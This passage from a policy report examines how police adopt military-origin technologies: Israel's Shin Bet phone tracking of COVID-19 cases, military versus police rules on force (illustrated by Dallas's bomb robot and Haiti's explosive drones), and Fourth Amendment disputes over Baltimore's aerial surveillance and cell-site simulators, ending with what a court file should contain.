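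Deputy Health Minister Yoav Kisch defended the Tool as life-saving, and early on it found many cases that interviews missed. From July to early September 2020, phone tracking alone identified 25,432 of 96,760 confirmed cases, or about 26%. By December its share had fallen to 7%, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021). Israel had expanded its interviewing in the meantime, and the army had taken over contact tracing from August.

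Critics argue that the Tool delayed that expansion by giving the government a ready-made answer. The Tool may also have held back the voluntary tracing app, which had about 900,000 users in early August 2020, in a country with some 5.6 million smartphones. In one week, 71,600 people downloaded the app and 74,000 removed it.

### What Israel's Supreme Court changed

The first searches had no legal basis. The Health Ministry asked the Shin Bet for help with one patient on 9 March 2020 and a second on 12 March, according to *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* (Cahane, 2021). The government then issued emergency regulations. On 19 March the Supreme Court ordered tracking under them to stop within days unless parliament set up committees to oversee it. Parliament set up the committees.

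In April the court ruled that the government's decision was lawful in the emergency, but that tracking could continue beyond the end of the month only if parliament passed a law authorizing it (*Ben Meir v. Prime Minister*, 2020, Versa translation). To protect journalists' sources, a majority also barred the Shin Bet from tracing journalists' contacts without the journalists' consent.

Parliament passed a temporary law in July that let the government authorise tracking, if there was no suitable alternative, for up to 21 days at a time. The law also required data to be deleted and gave people a right to appeal. According to Verfassungsblog, the government kept renewing the authorisation almost automatically. An interim report by the comptroller found several cases in which the Shin Bet had failed to delete information.

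The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) and other groups challenged the new law. The court dismissed two of their petitions in the summer of 2020 (ACRI, 2021) but accepted much of the next one on 1 March 2021. By then the groups could point to months of data on errors. Six of seven judges ruled that the government could no longer give the Shin Bet unlimited authority to trace patients' contacts, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, a summary by Israel's mission in Geneva. They left the law in place, gave the government two weeks to write specific criteria, and limited tracking to patients who did not cooperate with investigators. Amit wrote in his opinion that no other Western democracy had enlisted its secret service against the pandemic, Michigan Public reported.

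The law expired in July 2021, but in late November a new government used five-day emergency regulations to revive the tracking for the Omicron variant. *Israel's top court rejects petition against Omicron phone tracking* (Cyprus Mail, 2021) reported that the court rejected a petition against the regulations on 2 December, citing uncertainty about the variant. According to Cahane, the judges also relied on classified evidence about the Tool's effectiveness that the petitioners could not see.

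The government let the regulations lapse that same day. It gave professional reasons, but Cahane thinks opposition from several parties in parliament deterred it from seeking another law. If so, the April 2020 ruling did more to end the tracking than the March 2021 limits did, because it had established that the government could not continue for long without parliament's votes.

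## Replacing military rules on force with police rules

A wrong alert from the Shin Bet's system could confine someone at home until an appeal succeeded. When an alert guides a weapon, an appeal comes too late, so the rules on force have to keep anyone from acting on a wrong alert. Designers build military targeting software around the rules on whom soldiers may attack. A police buyer has to replace those with police rules on force, both in the manual and in what the screen shows.

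### What each body of law asks

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the rules on status and excessive civilian harm for wars between states. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. But it forbids incidental harm to civilians only when the harm is excessive, so soldiers can foresee a civilian's death and still attack lawfully.

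In war, soldiers may not attack someone who clearly shows an intention to surrender or is defenceless because of wounds. Most military lawyers think soldiers need not offer a fighter a chance to surrender before attacking, though some argue they must capture him if they can do so without risk.

The main limit on American police use of deadly force comes from *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). A Memphis officer had shot Edward Garner, an unarmed 15-year-old, as he climbed a fence after a burglary. The Supreme Court ruled that police may use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. They should also give a warning first where feasible.

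*Graham v. Connor* (1989) covers every kind of force. Courts ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, given how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. They must also allow for split-second decisions. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court added that judges must consider the events leading up to a shooting as well as the moment of danger.

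The UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990), one source of the international standards that make force a last resort, allow officers to kill intentionally only "when strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". American courts generally don't require officers to choose the least forceful option that would work, but a city can write the stricter UN standard into its own policy.

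None of these police rules contains a formula for acceptable bystander deaths. A police commander who expects an action to kill a bystander should almost always choose a different action. The rare exceptions are cases where a suspect is about to kill more people and officers can't stop the suspect any other way.

### An armed man at a window

A drone's camera shows a man with a rifle at a second-floor window, and there are residents in the flats on either side. In the table's scenario, soldiers have already identified him as an enemy fighter, but police know only what the camera shows.

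| What the camera shows | Soldiers in a war | Police |
|---|---|---|
| He stands holding the rifle | They may attack if the expected harm to residents is not excessive and they have taken feasible steps to reduce it | They have no grounds to shoot, and he may own the rifle legally. They can clear the flats, watch the exits and talk to him |
| He aims at people in the street | They may attack, with the same duties to residents | They may shoot to stop him, with a warning if there is time, but must avoid hitting residents |
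| He puts the rifle down and sits | They may still attack, because he has not surrendered | They may not shoot him, and should try to arrest him if he has committed a crime |
| He comes to the door with his hands up | They must not attack, and may take him prisoner | They may detain or arrest him if they have legal grounds |

The rules differ even more on the choice of weapon. Soldiers could lawfully use a small explosive that they expected to kill both the man and one neighbour if he was an important enough target. Police could not take his importance into account unless he was endangering someone.

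### What a targeting aid would have to report

Operators of such systems see information that software has already filtered, scored and put in order of priority, as Longo points out. A military display might label the man "hostile" with a confidence of 94%, which gives a police officer little to act on. A police version would have to report at least four things differently:

- **Surrender.** Soldiers need to know about it too, but police also need signs of confusion, such as a man who has not heard the order or doesn't understand it. A detector trained to find weapons may keep its marker on someone who has just dropped one.
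- **Imminence.** The display should show where the weapon points, who is within reach and how old the picture is. An alert should expire within seconds unless a new image supports it.
- **Lesser means.** A military aid may offer a choice of weapons. Police need to see whether officers have covered the exits, which flats they can still clear, whether a negotiator has made contact, and how long they can safely wait.
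- **Bystanders.** A single estimated number invites the kind of trade-off that soldiers make. Police need each person's position, and a clear mark on every room the camera cannot see into.

A camera can't show directly whether a person means to fire, so the accurate entry for intention will often be "unknown". Crews of the border laser treated unknown objects as hostile, and a score for intention would make it easier to repeat that mistake with people.

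Longo also warns that legal duties can turn into thresholds that an operator only has to confirm. An officer could tick four boxes in two seconds without considering any of them. Giving a reason aloud takes slightly longer, but the system records it with the image so that an investigator can check it later.

### Dallas: a bomb robot used as a weapon

The robot that Dallas police used to kill Micah Johnson in July 2016 had no AI. It was a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, a remote-controlled bomb-disposal machine with a camera and a two-way microphone, according to Popular Science's *Did The Dallas Bomb Robot Set A Precedent For Police?*. The case is still relevant to transfers of AI systems because the police had a new way to kill from a distance and no rule written for it.

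Johnson, an Army reservist, had shot dead five officers during a rally and then retreated into a college building. The police chief, David Brown, said that during hours of negotiation Johnson asked how many officers he had killed and said how many more he wanted to kill (Connecticut Public, 2016). The city's mayor said that Johnson had also threatened to blow up officers and refused an offer to come out safely.

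Brown asked his team for a plan, and they improvised one in 15 to 20 minutes. They attached about a pound of C4 to the robot, drove it close to Johnson and detonated the explosive. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found no sign in the department's 12 pages of training material that anyone had previously considered using the robot as a weapon. An army would normally review the legality of a new weapon before using it.

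KFYO's *Grand Jury Clears Dallas Police in 2016 Sniper Shooting* reports that Brown made the decision himself because negotiations had failed. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* reports that he said his only guidance on the explosive charge was "Don't bring the building down". Two students were hiding in the building during the standoff, and police brought them out the next morning.

In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers. The prosecutor said that all police shootings have to go to a grand jury, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reports that the authorities withheld ballistic reports, transcripts of the negotiations and other evidence. Because a grand jury decides only whether to bring criminal charges, its decision gave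 other departments no ruling on whether police may use explosives in this way or what they must try first.

Johnson very probably met the *Garner* test, since he had killed five people and said he wanted to kill more. It is harder to say whether the police bomb was strictly unavoidable. The Washington Times (2016) reported that critics asked why the robot had not carried something non-lethal. The mayor replied that Johnson might not have been bluffing about bombs, and that police later found bomb-making equipment at his home. A credible bomb threat weakens the case for waiting, but outsiders can't judge how credible the threat sounded that night without the transcripts.

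Sources disagree even on where the robot came from. MuckRock says it came through the 1033 program, while DW reports that the department bought it in 2008 for $151,000. Surplus equipment from the program is free, so the price suggests an ordinary purchase.

### Haiti: explosive drones from 2025

Haiti's security forces have used remote explosives on a far larger scale. In early 2025 Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé set up a task force to attack the gangs that controlled most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. According to AP (2026), it consists of private contractors and some police units, and operates outside the oversight of the national police. The contractors work for Vectus Global, the firm of Erik Prince, who founded the military contractor Blackwater.

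Analysts quoted in *Haiti turns to weaponized drones in fight against gangs* (Coletta, Mérancourt and Baran, 2025) say the drones appear to be commercial models fitted with improvised explosives. The published accounts describe people rather than software choosing the targets. Haiti provides evidence about the rules on force because its government used a battlefield weapon against criminal suspects in its own capital.

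Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, counted the dead in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026:

| Category | People killed |
|---|---|
| Children | 17 |
| Adults reportedly outside criminal groups | 43 |
| Everyone else | 1,183 |
| Total | 1,243 |

The 1,183 people in the third row may not all have been gang members. A senior researcher at the group said that it could not verify whether they belonged to criminal groups, according to Ross (2026), in *Most Victims of Haiti's Drone Strikes are Innocent Civilians*. Ross writes for a newspaper that strongly opposes the campaign, and the title goes further than the evidence, but the researcher's clarification matters. The 60 people in the first two rows, about 5% of the total, are a minimum, and nobody has published a reliable maximum.

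The UN's human rights office also counted 60 people without gang ties killed up to mid-January 2026, a count that included helicopter attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) reproduces the office's findings and later UN figures. In the first quarter of 2026, drone strikes killed or injured 69 people from the general population. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026), a release from the UN's office in the country, puts the second-quarter figure at nine, including six children. UN News' *Haiti* (2026) reports that explosive drones killed at least four people, including two children, and injured 10 from July to September. Known civilian harm from drones has fallen since the winter, but the UN figures don't show whether crews became more careful or carried out fewer strikes.

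A drone strike in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood on 20 September 2025 shows the legal problem. The drones attacked as a gang leader was about to hand out gifts to local children. Human Rights Watch counted nine dead, three of them children, and other counts are higher. Police rules would have allowed the strike only if the leader was threatening someone's life and officers could not stop him without setting off explosives in a crowd. The law of armed conflict might have made him a lawful target, but the attackers would still have had to show that the expected harm to the children was not excessive.

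### The Haitian government's case

The government responds that Haiti is at war. In July 2025 Fritz Jean, then head of the council that governed the country, said under-equipped police had no other way to stop the gangs' advance and needed air support to enter their territory (HaitiLibre, 2025). He also said nobody had reported collateral damage, although a health worker had told Coletta and colleagues months earlier that drones had injured at least nine civilians. An unnamed official told the same reporters that civilian casualties were "inevitable" and that, without the drones, gangs would have taken the wealthy district of Pétion-Ville.

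Gangs kidnapped, raped and killed on a huge scale, and one of Haiti's leading human rights groups supported the drones. Diego Da Rin, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, called them a "game changer" because they reached the gangs' strongholds and made their leaders more cautious. In March 2026 Fils-Aimé told the Hoover Institution (2026) that the gangs' share of the capital had fallen from 90% to 75%. He credited the police, the army and an international force, so the drones' contribution is unclear.

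Later evidence is less favourable. United Nations (2026), a July report by the Secretary-General, calls the gains in the capital "partial and fragile". It finds that operations in the Artibonite region inflicted losses on gangs without significantly reducing their capacity for violence. By autumn, gang members were returning to neighbourhoods they had lost. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, found that the strikes had killed no major gang leaders by March 2026. Leaders had dug shelters and surrounded themselves with civilians.

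Inside one country, the law of armed conflict applies only if the fighting is intense enough and the armed groups are organised enough, whether or not the violence is called a war. Some legal experts doubt that Haiti's gangs are organised enough. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, judged the strikes by human rights law and told the Human Rights Council in October 2025 that most were "likely unlawful", as Farge reported for Reuters. His office said the sole aim of an operation against a particular suspect should be to arrest and detain them.

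The authorities had apparently opened no investigation into the strikes by mid-January 2026, according to the same office. In May the government inaugurated special judicial units for mass crimes and financial crimes, but in August BINUH was still urging the government to begin the units' first investigations. In *Haiti*, Amnesty International asks the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework. A government should be able to answer both questions before the first flight.

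### Robots and armed drones in American policing

American police have nothing comparable to Haiti's drone campaign, and the border laser fires at drones, not people. A 2018 federal law forbids anyone to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission. North Dakota has also barred its police since 2015 from arming drones with lethal weapons, but that ban doesn't cover less lethal ones.

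Ground robots are harder to classify because officers can turn an ordinary bomb-disposal robot into a weapon in minutes, as Dallas police showed. Many departments own similar machines, so an inventory of "armed robots" would miss most of the robots that police could use as weapons. A council should ask what each robot can carry and who may decide to load it. San Francisco's supervisors debated these questions in 2022.

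The immigration agency ICE plans to buy four-legged Spot robots from Boston Dynamics. It published the plan on 27 August 2026 in a public forecast of purchases, with a budget of $1 million to $2 million and no competitive bidding, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026). *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (Barr, 2026) quotes the notice as describing "a remotely operated robotic capability for inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment". In September, ICE posted a second notice to gather information from the market, FedScoop reported, but neither notice is a contract.

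An ICE spokesperson said the robots would assess dangerous situations before people entered them. Berkemeyer reports in *ICE To Spend $2 Million On Strange New Kind Of K-9 Unit* that a senior Homeland Security official told NBC News the robots would not make arrests.

One critic told FedScoop that Congress must "put ICE's spending on a leash", and Caldwell (2026) places the plan within a drive for more arrests and deportations. ICE has also moved to buy gloves that deliver electric shocks. None of this shows that ICE plans to arm Spot. The purposes stated in its purchasing notice don't include using force, but they don't bind officers in the field. The list of accessories in any contract and the policy on use are better documents to check. WBUR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics' terms require American police users to publish that policy before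 they use Spot.

### Does distance make force rarer or more common?

Supporters of remote force argue that it protects officers and gives them time. An officer who might fire early for fear of being shot can instead watch through a robot's camera and wait for a clearer view, risking only the machine. Opponents reply that people use force more readily when they face no danger themselves.

The Dallas case supports the claim about protection, since nobody had to approach a man who had already killed five officers. It gives less support to the claim about patience, because the negotiators had been patient for hours before Brown used the robot as a weapon to end the wait.

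Haiti's figures on officers' safety are mixed. In the first quarter of 2026, operations by the security forces killed one police officer and injured nine, while more than 1,600 other people were killed or injured. These operations included ground raids, and nobody knows how many officers would have died without drones. In August 2025, a drone exploded by accident at a police base and killed two officers, according to Reuters' *1200 people dead as Haitian security forces ramp up targeting of gangs* (2026).

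There is little evidence that drone operators in Haiti waited for a threat before attacking. Human Rights Watch analysed seven videos of drone attacks and saw nobody who appeared to be acting violently or posing an imminent threat to life. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, but it shows that waiting for a threat was not a firm rule. Reported attacks rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January.

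This rise is consistent with the opponents' argument but doesn't prove it, because the government was also escalating its whole campaign. Haitian police also killed unlawfully at close range. Türk said that police units had summarily executed 174 people over alleged gang ties in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, security operations killed or injured at least 95 people without gang ties, only nine of them with drones. Weak rules and the lack of investigations probably explain more of the killing than distance does.

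Distance changes the legal argument for force. Danger to an officer is one of the main justifications for shooting, but an officer who is safely outside the building can't rely on it, so someone else must be in danger. A department could therefore forbid any lethal use of a robot or drone against a suspect whom officers have contained, unless he is about to kill or seriously injure someone and they cannot stop him by other means. It could also require officers to fit the robot with a microphone before any other equipment, and commit to publishing the record of negotiations after any death.

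## Meeting the law on searches and evidence

Police can break the law in how they find a suspect, before anyone uses force. Soldiers who trace a bomb-maker abroad rarely have to explain in court how they did it, but American police who use a military surveillance tool to get a lead may need a judge's permission, and prosecutors may have to show the defence what the tool recorded. The wide-area aerial camera and the cell-site simulator show what happens when police skip these steps.

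### What foreign intelligence work does without

Intelligence officers can record everyone in a foreign city first and decide later whom to look at. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. In the United States, police need probable cause for a warrant, and the warrant must describe the search narrowly enough to prevent a general hunt for evidence. Lawyers call this second requirement particularity.

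Military analysts have good reason to keep what they collect, because a car that seems irrelevant today may matter in a year. Police have a weaker case for keeping records of people whom nobody suspects. But the Constitution sets no deadline for deleting them, so any limit usually comes from a statute, a policy or a contract.

The last difference is disclosure. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that favours the accused and could affect the outcome. Defendants can also ask a judge to exclude evidence from an unlawful search.

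### From bomb-layers in Iraq to Baltimore

In 2006 and 2007, American forces in Iraq began flying cameras that photographed a whole town every second or so. When a roadside bomb exploded, analysts went back through the pictures to see who had buried it and which house they came from. Ross McNutt, an Air Force officer who led work on one of these systems, later founded Persistent Surveillance Systems in Ohio and offered the method to police.

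The company flew over Baltimore for several months in 2016. Private donors paid, so the contract did not go to the city's spending board, and residents had no way of knowing about the flights until news reports that August. This makes it hard to accept the Police Foundation's conclusion, reported by Baltimore Fishbowl, that the programme had not been secret. Maryland's public defender objected at the time that police might be holding images that could help to clear his clients. The police dropped the programme after the outcry, although the Police Foundation, now the National Policing Institute (2017), thought it could help to solve crimes and called for a more rigorous evaluation.

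The police tried again in 2020, and this time they announced the flights beforehand. The pandemic cut three planned public meetings to one, and the police streamed their presentation on Facebook instead. The spending board approved the contract on 1 April, and Arnold Ventures, a private philanthropy, contributed about $3.7 million. The planes flew from 1 May to 31 October.

The fullest description of the pilot is in the Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a ruling by the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states. The planes covered about 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day in good weather, and produced about 1,917 hours of coverage and nearly 6.7 million images. Detectives could ask for help with murders and attempted murders, shootings that injured someone, armed robberies and carjackings. The analysis worked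 like this:

1. Each image covered about 32 square miles and showed every person or vehicle outdoors as a blurred dot.
2. After a shooting, an analyst found the dots near the scene at the moment of the crime.
3. The analyst followed each dot from one image to the next, backwards to where it had come from and forwards to where it went.
4. A dot has no face or number plate, so the analyst looked for street cameras and plate readers along its route that might have caught it from the ground.
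5. The company aimed to send detectives a first briefing within 18 hours and a fuller report within 72. The report could also follow the people whom a suspect had met.

The contract limited the flights to daylight and the images to one pixel per person. The technology required neither limit, so a later contract could have dropped both. The method also had an obvious weakness, because when a dot went into a building, analysts could not tell whether the next dot to come out was the same person.

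### What the pilot achieved and which promises failed

Interim results from RAND (2021), a research organisation that evaluated the pilot, show a small benefit. The planes provided evidence on 10% of the crimes they were meant to help solve, partly because they did not fly at night. Among crimes that police had not solved within a day, the clearance rate was 7 percentage points higher for cases with aerial evidence than for similar cases without it.

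A 7-point gain matters in a city that cleared only 32% of its murders in 2019. But if it applied to at most a tenth of the target crimes, it would have raised the overall clearance rate by no more than 0.7 points, or seven cases per thousand. Crimes committed outdoors in daylight may also be easier to solve for other reasons, such as witnesses.

Earlier figures on how much the images helped differ widely. The Pulitzer Center reported that after more than 700 hours of flying, police credited the images with helping in one arrest. iNFOnews' *Baltimore Police releases report on aerial surveillance test* reported that, at the halfway point, police said arrests had closed 21% of cases with aerial images, compared with 16% of similar cases without them. Supporters and critics could therefore each cite an accurate figure from the same summer. By the end, the images had contributed to about 200 cases,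 at a cost of roughly $18,000 each if the company spent the whole budget.

Residents were less hostile than the press coverage suggested. The University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support* (2020) describes a survey of almost 850 people that found some support for the pilot. But the respondents could judge only the programme that the police had described to them.

The police had agreed to an outside audit by the Policing Project (2020), a group at New York University's law school. The audit found that the police mostly kept to the contract and their public statements, "with a few significant deviations", according to 1619 Education. Two of these deviations were central to the legal case.

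The first concerned deletion. The police commissioner had told the spending board that the company would delete unanalysed images after 45 days. The company kept everything for the first three months because of technical problems and because officers were unfamiliar with the programme. After that, it kept a whole day's images whenever police asked for help with a crime on that day and the planes had captured something relevant. Baltimore had so much crime that this meant keeping images from most days. Nothing stopped detectives from using the same images in another case.

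The second concerned tracking over several days, which the city had told the courts the system could not do. One investigation involved watching the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracking the people who came and went. Another report tracked a vehicle over three days and listed eleven stops. The city's lawyers replied that they had meant the system could not produce a single, unbroken track. That explanation may be sincere, but the distinction makes little difference to a driver whose stops are listed over three days.

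The Policing Project published its *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Program* and, in November 2020, filed a brief telling the appeals court what it had found. A council that commissions an audit should leave the auditor free to report its findings to a court, because a police force has little reason to correct its own account there.

### Why the court called it a search

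Community activists sued a few weeks before the first flight. A trial judge refused to stop the programme, and a panel of the Fourth Circuit appeals court agreed with him. A new mayor who opposed the flights took office in December 2020, and the city ended the contract in February 2021. By then the city had deleted all but 14.2% of the images. On 24 June 2021, the full Fourth Circuit ruled for the activists by eight votes to seven.

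The majority relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which police had obtained a robbery suspect's past locations from his phone company without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements, so obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It stressed that the records let police trace past movements and covered everyone, including people who were not under suspicion when the records were made.

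Chief Judge Roger Gregory found the same features in Baltimore. The planes recorded everyone's movements, so police did not have to choose whom to follow. The trial judge had thought the dots representing people were too anonymous, and the nightly gaps in the footage too long, for real tracking. Gregory answered that the phone records in *Carpenter* had gaps too, and that most people start and end the day at home, which helps police work out who a dot is. He cited a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four random points singled out 95% of them.

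Under the ruling, the search happens when police access the data, not when the camera takes a picture. A city might therefore argue that it can film everyone as long as detectives get a warrant before they look. The opinion offers little support for that argument, because the court also compared the mass collection itself to the general searches that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. But the court did not have to decide the point.

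Judge Harvie Wilkinson's strongest argument in dissent relies on older rulings on aircraft. The Supreme Court had let police photograph a fenced garden from 1,000 feet and look into a greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet, both without a warrant. Wilkinson did not see why dots on public streets were more private than the garden or the greenhouse. He added that tracks often lasted only a few hours and took an analyst hours to make, whereas police can get phone records cheaply and in bulk.

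The comparison with gardens works for a single image of a street, which shows almost nothing about anyone. It doesn't work for millions of images in sequence, because a month of them can show where someone worships and whom they visit. The point about labour was fair in 2020, but it depends on people doing the tracking. Software that follows the dots automatically would remove that limit without any change to the aircraft.

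Wilkinson also warned that a city without planes might turn to something worse, and pointed to Chicago's network of at least 35,000 cameras. That is a serious practical objection. A court can rule only on the system being challenged, so a council that gives up one kind of surveillance needs to watch what the police buy next.

### What other courts have done since

Courts disagree on how far *Carpenter* reaches. Weeks after the Baltimore ruling, the federal appeals court in Chicago held in *United States v. Tuggle* that police needed no warrant to point fixed cameras at a man's house for about 18 months. The appeals court in Denver ruled similarly in *United States v. Hay* (2024), about a camera aimed at a house for 68 days. Alaska's Supreme Court, by contrast, held in *State v. McKelvey* (2024) that the state's constitution requires a warrant when officers use a zoom lens to look into someone's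 garden from the air. None of these cases involved recording a whole city.

The most important later decision is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a bank robbery in Virginia, police used a warrant to make Google list the phones within 150 metres of the bank. Police narrowed the first list of 19 users to nine and then to three, and Google gave them the names of those three. On 29 June the court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining even two hours of this location data was a search.

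The decision weakens Wilkinson's argument about short tracks. The government had asked for a grace period of some hours in which location data would need no warrant. Justice Elena Kagan replied that limiting police to a short extract does not protect people if police can choose it with hindsight from a record of everything. Baltimore's detectives chose their images in this way.

But the Supreme Court also noted that phones follow their owners into homes and doctors' offices. It distinguished *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police used a radio beeper to follow a car on public roads. A city could argue that its planes, too, record only what happens in public. The court has not ruled on aerial tracking, so police outside the Fourth Circuit's five states have no binding answer, and a careful police lawyer would now tell them to get a warrant.

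A defendant can win on the search question and still have the conviction stand, even if the ruling changes how police act in later cases. In *Chatrie*, the court left open whether the warrant was valid and declined to consider the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence that officers obtained by reasonably relying on a warrant that later proves faulty. The trial judge had already admitted the location data under that exception.

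### How a cell-site simulator works

A phone looks for a strong signal from its own network, so phones near a simulator connect to its imitation mast and send the numbers that identify the handset and the subscriber. If police know a suspect's number, they drive around measuring the phone's signal until they find it. If they don't know the number, they collect identifiers at several places where the suspect is present and look for one that appears on every list.

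The second method narrows the list quickly. Suppose that 2,000 phones are in range at each place, and that each bystander's phone at the first place has a 1 in 100 chance of also being at each later one. The second list would leave about 20 phones besides the suspect's, and the third would usually leave none. People who live or work with the suspect would take longer to rule out. But even three short sessions would record thousands of bystanders' phones, so judges need to know how the device works before they approve its use.

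### The secrecy agreements

For years, judges often did not know that police were using cell-site simulators. The FBI required police departments to sign secrecy agreements before they bought the devices. The agreement that the sheriff of Erie County, New York, signed in 2012 required him to seek dismissal of a case, if the FBI asked, rather than reveal information about the device. Records released in 2015 showed that his office had used it 47 times in about four years and had a court order for only one of those uses. In Florida, emails showed officers agreeing to describe information from the device as coming from a "confidential source".

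The agreements started to fail when defence lawyers asked questions. In 2014 a Baltimore judge threatened to hold a detective in contempt for refusing to explain how police had found a phone, and prosecutors withdrew the evidence. In Tallahassee, a judge ordered police to show their device to the defence in a robbery case, and prosecutors offered the defendant six months' probation. St. Louis prosecutors dropped more than a dozen charges against three robbery suspects shortly before an officer was due to answer questions about the device, but they denied that the planned questioning was the reason.

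Secrecy therefore failed even by the police's own standards. It kept a useful device out of public debate for a while, but it also lost them cases against people who may well have been guilty. A detective told a Baltimore court in 2015 that the city's police had used the devices about 4,300 times, so lawyers had many old convictions to re-examine.

In *State v. Andrews* (2016), a Maryland appeals court threw out evidence that Baltimore police had found by tracking a man's phone into a house. The officers had a court order, but it was for recording the numbers a phone dials, and their application did not mention a cell-site simulator. The court held that they needed a warrant, and it criticised the secrecy agreement for preventing judges from getting the facts they needed.

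### Warrants and their gaps

In September 2015 the US Justice Department told its agents to get a warrant based on probable cause before using a cell-site simulator, except in emergencies and some other exceptional circumstances. Agents must explain the technique to the judge and delete data at least once a day when looking for a known phone, or at least every 30 days when trying to identify an unknown one. The Department of Homeland Security adopted a similar policy a month later. Neither policy binds a local force acting alone, but Washington State, California and Illinois passed laws in 2015 and 2016 that require their police to get warrants.

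Techdirt's *Court Shuts Down Federal Officers Who Wanted To Run A Stingray Device* (2026) attributes a decline in the use of cell-site simulators mainly to warrant rules. Techdirt has long criticized the devices. The article also cites changes in phone networks that made them less effective and Supreme Court rulings on phone privacy, and says both helped drive the main manufacturer out of the market. Nobody publishes a national count, so outsiders cannot separate the effects.

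In 2023 Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the Secret Service and the investigative arm of the immigration agency ICE had not always obtained the court orders they needed to use cell-site simulators, including in emergencies. ICE had also used the devices without an approved privacy assessment. These failures came more than five years after the department wrote its policy on the simulators, and were found only because someone outside the two agencies read the files.

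Immigration officers still use cell-site simulators. Forbes reported in September 2025 that ICE had obtained a warrant in Utah to use one to find a man it wanted to deport, and TechCrunch reported a month later that the agency had a contract of about $825,000 for vehicles fitted with them. Quintin (2026) argues in *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree* that anti-democratic governments will be tempted to use surveillance products for as long as the industry exists. The Utah case shows that the warrant requirement still had some force. But being in the country without permission is not always a crime, so a judge should check which offence an application names.

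A full description of a proposed search lets a judge weigh its effect on uninvolved people, as a case in Akron, Ohio, shows. On 15 June 2026, federal agents asked to run a cell-site simulator for up to 30 days, 24 hours a day, to identify a suspect's phones. They listed five places, including his home and two densely populated areas he often visited. The magistrate accepted that there was probable cause to believe he was using unknown phones for crime, but refused the warrant because it would have exposed thousands of uninvolved people and given agents "unbridled discretion" over whose movements to examine.

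The Akron request may well have complied with federal policy, which allows agents looking for an unknown phone to keep data for up to 30 days before deleting it. Following a department's own rules therefore does not ensure that a search is constitutional. The agents could probably have asked for a few sessions of an hour or less, at named places, with deletion after each comparison. It is unclear whether they tried, because the rest of the file is sealed.

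### Which control worked better

| Test | Baltimore ruling on aerial cameras | Warrant rules for simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Did it stop or change a use? | Only in part. The flights had already stopped when the pilot ended, and the ruling dealt with the data that remained | Yes. Agents who once told judges little now apply for warrants, and a judge can refuse |
| Did it survive a change of government? | Yes. It binds police in five states whoever is mayor | Yes so far, though a department can rewrite its own policy more easily than a state can repeal a law |
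| Did police bypass it? | No one has reported new flights over Baltimore, but the ruling does not reach other regions or settle the law on other cameras | Yes, at times. Inspectors found missing court orders, and emergencies remain an exception |

Warrant rules have changed officers' daily work more than the Baltimore ruling has, but the ruling is harder to undo. The flights stopped when the pilot programme ended, and the city then chose not to renew it. When judges asked the city's lawyer whether the flights could restart, he replied, "Not under this Mayor", and the Fourth Circuit observed that officials change their minds and new ones replace them. The ruling made it much harder for a later mayor to reverse the city's choice. Laws that require a council's approval before a purchase can take effect earlier than either warrant rules or a court ruling.

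Both controls fail if no one tells the judge about a search. The secrecy agreements made the warrant requirement ineffective for years by keeping searches hidden from judges.

### What the court file should contain

When a tool of military origin supplied the lead, the file should let a judge and a defence lawyer reconstruct how police got from the tool to the defendant. It should include:

- **The tool and its operator.** The file should give the maker, model and software version, and name the agency or contractor that ran it. If a neighbouring force or a federal partner ran the search, its records belong in the file too.
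- **The legal authority.** This means the warrant and the whole application, including what officers told the judge about how the tool works and how many bystanders it would record. In an emergency, it means a note of the time and the reason, and any later application to a court.
- **The search log.** The log should show who searched, when, and for what, with every result. The dots that an analyst followed and then abandoned matter as much as the one that led to the defendant.
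- **The original data and a record of deletions.** Baltimore kept images from within a quarter of a mile of each tracked point and deleted most of the rest. That protected residents' privacy, but a defendant who said he had been two miles away could no longer use the planes to prove it. Police should notify the defence before deleting data from an open case, or ask a judge to hold it under seal.
- **Known errors.** The defence needs test results from conditions like those in the case, and any earlier occasion on which the tool pointed to the wrong person.
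- **Other evidence.** Officers should record what they knew before they used the tool and what they found independently afterwards, so that the judge can see how much of the case rests on it.
- **Secrecy terms.** Any agreement that limits what officers may say should go to the judge before the hearing. If police cannot explain a tool in court, they should not use it to build a case.

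## Checking software that merges records and ranks people

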